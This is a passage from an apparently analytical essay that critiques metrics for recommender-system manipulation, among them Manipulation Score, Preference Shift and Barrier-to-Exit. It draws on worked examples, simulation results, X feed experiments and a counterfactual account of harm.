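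The fraction is the overlap between the top $d$ items of the two rankings. The sum averages this overlap over all depths, with weights that shrink as $d$ grows. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top of the ranking. A shift of 0 should mean that the rankings are identical, and a shift of 1 means that they have no items in common.

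Suppose Ana's three favourites are a bread video, a travel video and a woodworking video, in that order. A month later the woodworking video comes first, followed by bread and travel. The top items differ, so the overlap at depth one is 0. At depth two the rankings share bread, which makes it 1/2, and at depth three it is 1. The formula needs an adjustment for such short lists. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) uses a standard one, which assumes that the overlap at the last depth continues indefinitely. With $p=0.5$,

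$$PS=1-\left[0.5\left(0+0.5\cdot\tfrac12+0.25\cdot 1\right)+0.125\right]=0.625.$$

With $p=0.9$, the same change in Ana's favourites gives a shift of only 0.145. A large shift is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $p$, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the value they used.

The formula also leaves out revenue and any mistake in Ana's judgement. With $p=0.5$, the result would be 0.625 whether a decoy had drawn her in, she had discovered a hobby she loves, or a friend had given her a set of chisels.

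### Manipulation within a single list

Two of the four simulated environments concern a single slate. The first uses the transport example, with a few hundred variations on the four options. The researchers compared DeepFM, which scores each item separately, with SetRank, a reranking method that considers the whole list at once. When all the training data came from a strategy that exploits decoys, SetRank's lists had a higher click rate than DeepFM's and a lower share of clicks on favourites. This makes sense, because only a method that considers the whole list can fully represent the effect of one item on another. The click rate varied by less than one percentage point across the experiment, while the favourite's share ranged from about 20% to 45%, so in this environment small gains in clicks can come with large moves away from the favourite.

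The second environment is more realistic. Its simulated users come from a model trained to imitate clicks in a log of web search sessions, with 35,000 queries and ten candidate documents for each. The algorithms order five of the ten at a time. These are the results when half of the training data came from each extreme strategy:

| Strategy | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
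|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by initial scores | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Choose the order with most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough number of clicks on favourites. Between the two extreme strategies, which differ the most, this number falls from about 16.4 to 12.8 per 100 documents shown, so the extra clicks partly replaced clicks on favourites. This is worse for the user than the invented example of systems A and B, in which clicks on favourites did not fall.

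The evidence about reranking is weaker. SetRank gets 0.2 points more clicks than DeepFM and its share of favourites is 1.7 points lower, but Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error. LambdaFM, which scores items one at a time like DeepFM but is trained by comparing them in pairs, has a higher Manipulation Score than SetRank. They comment that LambdaFM's lower FCTR and lower CTR show that not every departure from users' preferences is an effective manipulation. Their score doesn't reflect this distinction, because it adds the loss of favourites to the gain in clicks, and a list can score highly through the loss of favourites alone.

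The score also tends to rise with random variation. If an algorithm happens to do better than the unbiased ranking on one list, the formula counts the difference as zero, so it can't offset a list on which the algorithm does worse. Even harmless variation therefore raises the average score over thousands of lists above 1.

### The comparison-bias case

To explain these results, the researchers examined one simulated user and two documents, the user's favourite and one the user liked moderately. The moderate document disappoints the user if it follows the favourite, while the favourite benefits from the comparison if it comes second. The model re-evaluates the user's preference scores for both documents after the first has appeared. These scores add up to 1.96 when the favourite comes first and 2.26 when it comes second, which is about 15% higher. The researchers call this comparison bias,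 the tendency to choose an item more readily after seeing a similar but worse one.

The researchers then trained the algorithms only on data from the click-maximising strategy and checked whether the algorithms used this trick. DeepFM placed the user's favourite at an average position of 2.56 out of five and the least favourite at 3.47. For SetRank both averages were almost exactly 3.00, which the researchers take as evidence that SetRank manipulates more.

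However, 3 is also the average position under a random order, so the averages show only that SetRank no longer favours the items users like best. To show that it reliably puts worse items first to make better ones look good, the researchers would need to report how often a moderately liked document appears just before a favourite.

### Change over repeated recommendations

The other two environments let users' preferences change from round to round. In the third, 100 items cover ten topics, and each user has a limited amount of time. Items vary in hidden quality, and higher-quality items leave the user more time to see others. A planning strategy chooses topics by their expected clicks over the whole session. It gets fewer clicks than ranking by initial preferences for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Its Preference Shift after 20 rounds is 0.0203, compared with 0.0024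 for ranking by initial preferences, and 28% of its clicks go to favourites, compared with 67%.

An algorithm that used recent clicks came closer to the planner than one that didn't. Its Preference Shift was 0.0140 against 0.0074, and its share of clicks on favourites was 32% against 53%. It also got slightly more clicks, 38.3% against 37.3%.

The planner gains clicks by moving users towards topics with higher average quality. In the simulation, "quality" only determines how long people stay, so it may not reflect how good an item is. If it does, the strategy with the largest Preference Shift is also the one that leads people to better material.

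The fourth environment imitates players' responses to recommendations in NetEase games. The researchers tested three models (GRU, DIN and BERT4Rec, the last only in the journal version), each in two forms. The "fixed" form uses only the player's clicks from before the test, and the "updated" form also uses clicks made during it. All the training data came from an algorithm trained by trial and error to maximise clicks. In the table below, the column for clicks on favourites is a rough calculation from the two columns before it.

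| Strategy | Click rate | Share on favourites | Clicks on favourites per 100 items | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by initial scores | 43.8% | 100.0% | 43.7 | 0.650 |
| GRU, fixed | 46.4% | 69.7% | 32.3 | 0.758 |
| GRU, updated | 48.6% | 63.7% | 30.9 | 0.766 |
| DIN, fixed | 45.3% | 69.2% | 31.4 | 0.757 |
| DIN, updated | 48.1% | 67.4% | 32.4 | 0.764 |
| BERT4Rec, fixed | 45.7% | 69.5% | 31.8 | 0.756 |
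| BERT4Rec, updated | 49.5% | 61.1% | 30.2 | 0.769 |
| Learned to maximise clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% | 31.3 | 0.774 |

All three models got more clicks when they could use recent history, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites and Preference Shift was larger. With DIN, the number of clicks on favourites rose while their share fell, as in the invented example. For the other two models, both the number and the share fell.

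The differences in Preference Shift are small, between 0.007 and 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the strategy that ranks by initial scores has a shift of 0.65, although its users click almost exclusively on their original favourites. One possible reason is that the simulation adds each clicked item to the player's history, so any click can change later preferences. Another is that the researchers may have stopped the sum at $K$ items without an adjustment, which would give two identical rankings a shift of $p^K$ instead of zero. Either way, a shift of 0.76 doesn't mean that the recommender replaced three quarters of anyone's tastes. In a later graph, the researchers subtract the 0.65, which makes the numbers easier to interpret.

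### The effect of the training data

Training data had the most consistent effect across the experiments. When more of the data came from a strategy that aims only for clicks, the trained algorithms generally got more clicks, and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. A company could therefore replace a manipulative algorithm and still have the problem, because the new algorithm learns from the old one's logs.

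The training data also affected which kind of algorithm looked worse. In the game experiment, when little of the data came from the click-maximising algorithm, the fixed models had a lower share of clicks on favourites and a larger Preference Shift than the updated models. The researchers suggest that the updated models had learned irrelevant patterns from players' recent clicks. The claim that models using recent history manipulate more therefore holds only for some training data.

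Zhu and colleagues also infer that more powerful models respond more strongly to manipulation in their data. The search experiment is hard to use as evidence for this because they are inconsistent about what the mix ratio means. They first define a ratio of 1 as data entirely from the click-maximising strategy, but in the case study they give that meaning to a ratio of 0. When explaining why SetRank has the highest share of clicks on favourites near a ratio of 1, they describe that data as free of manipulation.

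### What simulated users cannot show

The paper concludes from the search experiment that "real users can also be heavily manipulated", but no real person used any of the trained algorithms. The experiment shows that an algorithm can find orderings that raise predicted clicks in a model of searchers. This is evidence about real users only to the extent that the model correctly predicts how people react to orderings they may never have seen.

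In the transport environment, people fall for decoys because the researchers chose a formula with that property. The results still show that ordinary training on clicks is enough for an algorithm to learn to exploit a weakness if users have one, but they can't show how many users have such a weakness or how strongly it affects them.

The initial preferences in the search experiment may include some of the influence of ranking that the researchers were trying to remove. The click model processes a page from top to bottom, so it makes the same prediction for a document shown alone as for that document in first place. Searchers may click on the first result partly because they trust the search engine to have put the best one there.

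The simulation also has the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. The journal version assumes that behaviour reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so a click that Ana regrets two seconds later still counts as a preference. Each slate experiment lasts a single round, so the simulated user's underlying tastes never change. The Manipulation Score measures how the arrangement of a list affects clicks, though the arrangement may have no lasting effect on anyone.

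### The phrase in quotation marks

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in this work as "any significant change in preference", in quotation marks, but the phrase isn't in the preprint or the journal version. The closest wording, which is in both, is a conclusion from the game experiment that manipulative recommendations cause "more significant changes in user preferences". There, the changes are a result of manipulation, not its definition.

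The quoted phrase is closer to the survey's own wording. In an earlier passage on harm, which cites the same preprint, Carroll and colleagues write that using a person's initial state as the baseline implicitly assumes that "any significant change from it is harmful". They may have used the later quotation marks for a paraphrase. Their survey came out shortly before the journal version, so they can't have been responding to the definition added there.

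The paraphrase is a mostly fair description of Preference Shift. The metric increases with any change in a user's top items, whatever caused it and whether or not the user benefits. It has no threshold for a significant shift, but the researchers treat a larger shift as more manipulation, and in the journal version's introduction they propose to measure manipulation by the long-term shift in preferences.

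The paraphrase doesn't fit the Manipulation Score. A list can be manipulative even if the user's tastes never change, as in the decoy example, and it can score 1 even if they have changed completely. Carroll and colleagues also leave out the preprint's explanation that such recommendations are manipulative because they exploit weaknesses in people's judgement. Exploiting those weaknesses is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation than a change in taste is.

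But neither metric tests for such a weakness, so the criticism has some force even against the Manipulation Score. The items around a video can change its value to Ana for good reasons. An introduction to sharpening chisels may make her want the second lesson, which she would have ignored on its own. If she clicks on both lessons and neither was among her initial favourites, the list could score as manipulative even though she made no mistake.

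The condition added in the journal version moves the definition closer to what Carroll and colleagues describe. It requires a change in preference and a gain in revenue, but no exploited weakness, so it would include every profitable change in taste. The revenue requirement excludes some changes, but perhaps not many on a service that earns more whenever its users find something new to watch.

### Later measures of preference change

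*SimUSER* (2025), which presents a simulator in which large language models play the users, includes a similar before-and-after test. A recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and the users rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Ratings for the genres they kept seeing tended to rise, mainly after the twentieth page, while ratings for very different genres were generally lower. The researchers call this an exposure effect, the tendency to like what one has seen often, and don't describe it as manipulation.

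The test is easier to interpret than Preference Shift because it shows which tastes moved and in which direction. But a language model's rating depends on the text it has just processed, so a change in its ratings may not correspond to anything lasting in a person. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identifies a related problem in simulators of this kind, including SimUSER. Making an inactive simulated user more active changed which items it chose, even though its stated preferences stayed the same. An apparent shift in taste could therefore come from a setting unrelated to taste.

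The 2026 study of identity cues applies the same overlap formula to a recommender's lists instead of a user's favourites. It measures how much the recommendations change when a request mentions the user's identity. The formula captures only the size of a change, so the study also needs its separate measure of whether the recommendations move towards items associated with that group. Preference Shift also captures only the size of a change, but it has no separate measure of direction.

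*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences. It measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a comparison system, so change that would happen under both doesn't count against the recommender. It describes preference change itself as natural and focuses on large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave the person worse off. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* likewise uses a mathematical model that measures how far users' opinions drift separately from how much users benefit.

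*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is almost the reverse of Preference Shift. It captures how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. The researchers used it to test whether Amazon's book recommendations had made such changes harder over time. They reason that a company may profit from keeping its customers predictable. A service that kept Ana's tastes as they were could have a Preference Shift close to zero and a high Barrier-to-Exit.

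## Why equating manipulation with influence causes problems

In its most defensible form, the view that Carroll and colleagues criticise is that a recommender manipulates a user if and only if it causes a significant change in the user's preferences. Zhu and colleagues never put it this way, and perhaps nobody has, but people adopt something like it whenever they treat a high Preference Shift as proof of manipulation.

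The word "causes" improves on comparing Ana's tastes before and after, because it excludes changes that would have happened without the service. The definition also has a practical advantage, because applying it doesn't require knowing what the company intended, whether Ana noticed anything, or whether the change was bad for her.

It seems possible for a recommender to greatly change someone's preferences without manipulating them, and to manipulate someone whose preferences stay the same. Either case would make the definition wrong. The word "significant" is also ambiguous. It can mean "statistically detectable" or "large", and a change can easily be one without the other.

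### Large changes that are not manipulation

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that helps a reader stay informed by updating her beliefs. Suppose Ana's news app shows her several accurate reports that the river near her house is polluted, and she stops wanting to swim there. The app greatly changed what she wants, but it would be odd to say it manipulated her.

A defender of the definition could reply that only Ana's beliefs changed. She wanted to stay healthy all along, and now she knows that the river is bad for her. This reply is fair, but it requires anyone applying the definition to separate preferences that depend on beliefs about the world from those that don't. A measure based on clicks can't do this, because it would record only that Ana no longer opens articles about wild swimming.

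Accurate information can also manipulate people. As Carroll and colleagues point out, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. If a railway company's app did this to Ana, her wish to fly might fall by exactly as much as her wish to swim did after she read the pollution reports. But the pollution reports gave her a fair picture of the river, while the crash reports would leave out all the flights that landed safely.

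The reply about beliefs doesn't work for tastes that change through experience. Suppose a music service adds one jazz recording a week to Ana's playlist. At first she finds the music shapeless. After three months she can follow what the players are doing and looks forward to the next recording. The service has changed her taste itself. A friend could have done the same by lending her records, and nobody would accuse the friend of manipulation.

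Now suppose the service chose jazz because the licence fees were lower. Some people would become suspicious, and others wouldn't, since Ana enjoys the music just as much. Those who do are reacting to the service's reason for choosing jazz, because her taste has changed as much as before. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, similarly describes manipulation as steering people in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's own considered interests.

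People also ask for their preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics, and a teaching system that chooses the order of exercises. The teaching system would be useless if it didn't change its students' beliefs. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recipe service that changed this preference would help him, but under the broad definition it would also be manipulating him.

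A defender could accept all these verdicts and use "manipulation" as a neutral word, so that some manipulation is good. Carroll and colleagues note that some would call opt-out organ donation a beneficial manipulation. Registering people as donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors on the register, largely because changing a default takes effort. But the scheme works through people's inertia, whereas Ana came to like jazz by listening to it. If one word covers both, people will need another word for influence that works around someone's judgement, and they will have to define that one instead.

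### Changes measured from the starting point

Under the strongest form of the broad definition, only changes that the recommender caused count as manipulation. Researchers who compare a user's later preferences with her initial ones may not be able to tell which changes those are. For example, a music service that recorded Ana's tastes on November 1 and again on December 20 would probably find that she had become much fonder of Christmas songs, but she would also have become fonder of them if she had listened to the radio instead.

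A study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), summarised in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, shows that measuring a recommender's influence against users' starting point can be misleading. The content users encountered became slightly less diverse over time, but it narrowed less among those who followed the site's recommendations than among those who didn't. Someone who looked only at the first group might have blamed the recommender for the narrowing. Because users decided whether to follow the recommendations, the comparison doesn't establish that the recommender kept their viewing more varied, but it does make it hard to attribute the whole decline to the recommender.

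Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to using a person's initial state as the baseline, since people change even when nobody manipulates them. A defender of the broad definition can accept this objection because it concerns how researchers measure change. But the defender then has to estimate how Ana's tastes would have developed without the service, and observing her at two points in time is no longer enough.

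### Manipulation that leaves preferences alone

Suppose an online shop's recommender has learned that Ana buys things she doesn't need when she has been browsing for hours. At one in the morning it shows her a set of chisels for £180, and she buys it. The next day she sends it back, annoyed with herself. She likes woodworking as much as before and still has little interest in expensive chisels. Because her preferences haven't changed, the broad definition doesn't count this as manipulation, even though the recommender made the sale by exploiting her tiredness.

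*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of conversational AI, uses a definition that could include this case. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, regardless of what the person ends up preferring. Under that definition, Ana's unchanged tastes would not rule out manipulation, though whether a shop's recommender does anything "deliberately" is a separate difficulty.

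In practice, a researcher might count the chisels as a change in preference. *Recommended Selves* describes someone who has no preference between two kinds of video and watches one only because it is eye-catching. A system that relies on behaviour can't distinguish this person from someone who prefers that video. It would likewise treat Ana's purchase as evidence of a taste for expensive tools. The researcher would then reach the right verdict through a mistake about what Ana likes, and the same mistake would lead to wrong verdicts about other people.

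A natural fix is to count any significant change a recommender makes to someone's preferences or behaviour as manipulation. This would include the chisels, but also nearly every recommendation that works. Recommenders put a video at the top of the slate to make people more likely to watch it. Counting all such influence as manipulation makes the problem of harmless changes much worse.

### Holding preferences in place

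A recommender might also work against its users by preventing a change. If Ana is growing tired of cookbooks but the shop shows her little else, she may keep buying them longer than she otherwise would.

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Jonathan Rystrøm looked for evidence of this in Amazon's book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed the study's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, in 2019 and tried it out on MovieLens. For each customer and each category of book, Rystrøm first computed an inferred preference in each period,

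$$c_t^i=\sum_j m_{tj}^i\,r_{tj},$$

where $r_{tj}$ is the customer's rating of book $j$ and $m_{tj}^i$, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits category $i$. The customer's normal range for that category runs from two standard deviations below her recent average to two above it. She counts as having changed her preference when her score goes from above this range to below it. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores that fall inside the range along the way.

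Suppose Ana's normal range for cookbooks stays between 1 and 8, and her scores over five periods are 9, 5, 4, 3 and 0. Her Barrier-to-Exit is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. If her scores had been 9, 5 and 0, the total would have been 5. A higher total is meant to indicate that a customer had to give the system more signals before her changed taste showed.

The data included about 51 million ratings by roughly 15 million people. Only about 350,000 of them had rated more than 20 books, and only about 51,000 of those had changed their preferences in the sense just described. Rystrøm modelled the logarithm of their 84,806 Barrier-to-Exit values, with allowances for differences between customers, for differences between the 330 categories, and for how many books each customer rated during the change. Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year. Over twenty years this compounds to

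$$1.018^{20}\approx 1.43,$$

an increase of about 43%.

This is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender held anyone's tastes in place, and Rystrøm says the study isn't a "smoking gun". The ratings are an indirect record of what the recommender learned from, since Amazon also used purchases and browsing. The customers in the sample were unusually active, and the study didn't compare them with customers who bought books without recommendations. Someone who loses interest in cookbooks slowly would have a high Barrier-to-Exit even at a shop with no recommender, so the increase might reflect changes in who was rating books or in what was on sale.

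Barrier-to-Exit also leaves out the cases that would matter most. It can be calculated only for customers who eventually changed, so a customer whom the system kept from ever leaving a category has no score. Customers who moved from above their range to below it in one step have no score either. Finding out how often recommenders trap people would require a measure that covers those who stayed.

Still, Rystrøm's question is sensible, and the broad definition handles it badly if "change" means a difference between Ana's current and earlier tastes. A defender can instead compare her actual tastes with those she would have had without the service. If she would have moved on from cookbooks and the service kept her interested in them, then it did cause a difference in her preferences. This definition is better, but it is harder to apply than simply measuring how far her tastes have moved, and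 it still counts jazz as manipulation and the late-night chisels as innocent.

### Detectable or large

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as extreme. In ordinary speech, a significant change is a big or important one. The difference matters for recommenders because large platforms can run experiments on millions of people, and at that scale even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

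Suppose a video service scores each user's liking for woodworking from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. It gives a new ranking to one million randomly chosen users and keeps the old one for another million. The average score under the new ranking turns out to be 0.1 points higher. The standard error of the difference is

$$20\sqrt{\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}+\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.028,$$

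so the difference is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. If the new ranking had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in ten thousand experiments. The result is highly significant, yet 0.1 points is one two-hundredth of a standard deviation, and no user would notice it.

With 1,000 users in each group, the standard error would be about 0.89, and the same 0.1-point shift would be undetectable. With 100 in each group, even a 2-point shift would be less than one standard error from zero. If "significant" means "statistically detectable", then whether a recommender counts as manipulative depends partly on how many users the researchers tested, so the same algorithm could count as manipulative at a large company but not at a small one.

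Rystrøm reported the annual growth rate as well as the significance test because a sample that large gives tiny p-values even for small effects. The 1.8% growth rate is about 30 standard errors from zero, so the trend in these data is very unlikely to be a fluke, but the test doesn't show whether 1.8% a year is a lot.

A small average shift can still include large changes in individual users, though. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every user moved by 0.1, or that one user in 500 moved by 50 and the rest didn't move at all. In the second case, the service transformed the tastes of about 2,000 of the million people who got the new ranking. An average can also be zero because some people moved up and others moved down by the same amount. The broad definition concerns a recommender's effect on an individual user, which an average over many users doesn't establish.

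If "significant" means "large", someone has to set a threshold, and it's hard to see what would justify one number over another. A five-point shift in Ana's liking for woodworking hardly matters, but the same shift in her attitude to gambling might. The threshold could vary with how much each change matters, but then the definition would depend on judgements about harm and importance, which it was supposed to avoid.

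### The same size in opposite directions

Experiments on social media feeds test the definition with real people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version published in *Science*, November 2025) describes an experiment conducted on X, without the company's cooperation, in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension that reordered the posts in their feed before they saw them.

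The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four. They left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, and for others they added hostile posts chosen to agree with the participant's politics. Each group had its own control group, which saw X's usual ranking.

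The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards the other party. 1,256 people completed the study. The table gives the effects reported in the preprint relative to the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals for the thermometer.

| | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
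| Warmth, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, surveyed within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveyed within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as a sense of liking or disliking, so warmth towards a political party counts as one, even though it isn't a taste for items in a slate. The change in warmth is statistically significant in both experiments and about the same size, so under the broad definition either both feeds manipulated people or neither did. Many people would worry more about the feed that made users more hostile, but they couldn't justify that by the size of the change.

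The figures also don't establish whether the changes are large. Two points out of 100 sounds small, but Piccardi and colleagues find that it equals about three years of the long-term growth in partisan hostility in the United States, after one week of a different feed. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that the effects would last for three years, or even a month. The effects on anger and sadness had already faded by the time of the survey.

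Recording the direction of the change as well as its size would distinguish the two feeds, but it wouldn't show which direction is bad. More careful measurement with the thermometer wouldn't settle that either. Someone has to decide that warmer feelings towards the other party are better, or at least that a feed shouldn't make them colder. Most readers will probably agree in this case, but others might reply that voters should feel colder towards a party that behaves badly, and that the deceptive feed is the one that hides the evidence.

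The feeds also can't be distinguished by whether users noticed the reranking or by evidence that it increased revenue. Most participants (74.2%) reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says in Northeastern University's news report on the study that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. This was true of both feeds. In their journal version, Zhu and colleagues added the condition that the change must increase revenue. Neither feed had a detectable effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X, so this condition gives no grounds for accusing either of manipulation.

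The choice of baseline also matters. X's usual ranking was the baseline for both feeds, but it isn't neutral, since somebody designed it. Suppose X had always placed hostile posts far down and then switched to its current ranking. If the effect reversed, users would become about two points colder towards the other party, and the ranking used as the control would count as manipulation.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

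But the effect might not reverse. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts people didn't follow and changed the order of posts. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

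Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their views on policy and current events more conservative than those of people who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these views.

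Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what people did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, some people began to follow those activists, and those people kept seeing the posts after the algorithm was off. This explanation is plausible, and data on whom people followed support it. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and so respond differently.

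The result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the broad definition in an audit. An auditor who switched the algorithm off for seven weeks and found no significant change would conclude that, under that definition, it wasn't manipulating anyone. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the algorithm had already influenced users, and the effect lasted after it was switched off. Such an experiment measures the difference between continuing to use a recommender and stopping, so it can't show how the recommender affected the same users in the years before.

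The verdict also depends on which attitudes the researchers ask about. The same algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how warmly they felt towards the two parties. An auditor who asked only about those would have found no effect. Some of the attitudes that did change are also closer to beliefs than to preferences. Ranking crime above health care as a government priority is a preference, while a view about whether an investigation undermines democracy is at least partly a belief.

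None of this establishes that X manipulated its users. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations, and it may have persuaded some of them. Two readers can accept the figure of 0.12 standard deviations and still disagree about whether this was political manipulation or whether people came across arguments they found convincing and chose to hear more.

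### The measure as a warning signal

The strongest case for measuring all change is that it lets people postpone disagreements about which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues accept that deciding which shifts in belief and preference are harmful will be "politically fraught". If a regulator declared that colder feelings towards the other party count as manipulation and warmer ones don't, it would be taking a political position, even if a popular one. Requiring platforms to report every shift of more than two points, in either direction, would be much less political. Some researchers go further and treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm.

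The measure isn't fully neutral, because somebody still has to choose which preferences to track, what to compare them with and how much change is too much. *Constructive Alignment*, which proposes limits on preference change, acknowledges that the appropriate baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. A fourteen-year-old's taste in music can change completely in a year without any algorithm's influence, so she would constantly exceed a limit suited to her grandmother. When preferences aren't directly observable, the proposal also allows researchers to compare what people choose in a fixed situation, which brings back the late-night chisels problem. But the choices behind the measure are open to inspection, and people who disagree about harm may find it easier to agree on them.

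A defender of the broad measure can give up the claim that large changes *are* manipulation and still treat a limit on change as a safeguard. On this view, a large change is only a reason to look more closely, as a fever is for a doctor. Examples of harmless large changes don't refute this view, because it doesn't claim that every large change is manipulation.

This answers the objection about jazz, because a reviewer can look at the flagged account, see that Ana enjoys the music and close the case. It doesn't answer the objection about manipulation without change. That objection is more serious for a screening test than for a definition, because a reviewer never sees the cases the screen misses.

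Suppose a service has 10,000 users and has manipulated 100 of them. An auditor flags everyone whose preferences have shifted by more than a certain amount. This catches 60 of the manipulated users, along with 990 (10%) of the other 9,900. About 5.7% of the 1,050 flagged users were manipulated, compared with 1% of all users. Searching only the flagged accounts is therefore almost six times as efficient, which could make the screen well worth using. But it misses 40 manipulated users, who may well be the ones whose tastes the service exploited or kept from changing.

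The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that manipulated users are six times as likely as others to show a large shift. If they were no more likely, 1% of the flagged users would be manipulated, the same share as among everyone else, and the screen would be useless. An auditor can't check the assumption by measuring preference change alone. The auditor would need a set of users already classified as manipulated or not by some other standard, and that standard would be the definition of manipulation.

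It's true that a screening test isn't a definition, but reviewers still have to decide whether each flagged account shows manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* argues that researchers can't assess manipulation by detecting influence alone and must judge the influence against the user's own goals. Ana's file would show a reviewer that her liking for woodworking had risen from 20 to 80 in three months. To decide whether anything was wrong, the reviewer would want to know whether she would have taken up woodworking without the service, and whether she is glad she did.

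## Which changes would have happened anyway, and which the user wants

A reviewer who asks whether Ana would have taken up woodworking without the service is making a comparison that philosophers also use to define harm. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted account of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This is difficult to apply to changes in taste because someone has to decide what would have replaced the service, and whether to use Ana's old tastes or her new ones to judge if she is better off.

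### Harm compared with an alternative

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula. They begin with a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but the mild drug kills nobody, while half of the people whom the risky drug kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

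The harm done by an action $a$ in context $x$, once its outcome $y$ is known, is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, used as the baseline, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have led to. $P$ is the probability of each such outcome $y^*$, given what actually happened, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person. Because of the maximum, only outcomes in which she would have been better off count towards harm. A matching formula for benefit counts the others.

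If Ana rates her evenings at 60 out of 100, and without the service would have been equally likely to rate them at 70 or 40, the expected harm is half of 10, or 5, and the expected benefit is half of 20, or 10. On average the service has improved her evenings by 5 points, but there is an even chance that it has made them worse.

An experiment can measure only the net effect, benefit minus harm, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the service. A trial of the two drugs would find identical survival rates however many patients took part. To separate benefit from harm, a researcher needs a model of how the action produces its effects, and can't fully check the model's assumptions against the data.

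The answer also depends on the default action, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. In their example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. She hasn't harmed him if the default is to give him nothing. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so she has harmed him by not doing so. We therefore have to judge what Alice owes Bob before we can calculate harm. Likewise, a service that never shows Ana a documentary she would have loved may only have failed to benefit her, but it could have harmed her if she pays for a documentary subscription.

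A harm isn't always excused because it would have happened anyway. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals Bob's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, yet the first thief clearly harmed him. They reach this verdict by calculating the direct harm, which leaves out the fact that the first theft prevented the second. Competing recommenders raise a similar problem. If this service hadn't kept Ana up until two in the morning, a rival app might have, and a reviewer has to decide whether to include the rival in the comparison.

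The formula takes $U$ as given, which is reasonable for patients who want to survive. But a recommender can change what Ana values, so $U$ for the same evening may depend on whether her old or new tastes are used. Harm also differs from manipulation, since a doctor can harm a patient through an honest mistake. The part of the account that helps define manipulation is its comparison with a baseline.

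### Safe shifts

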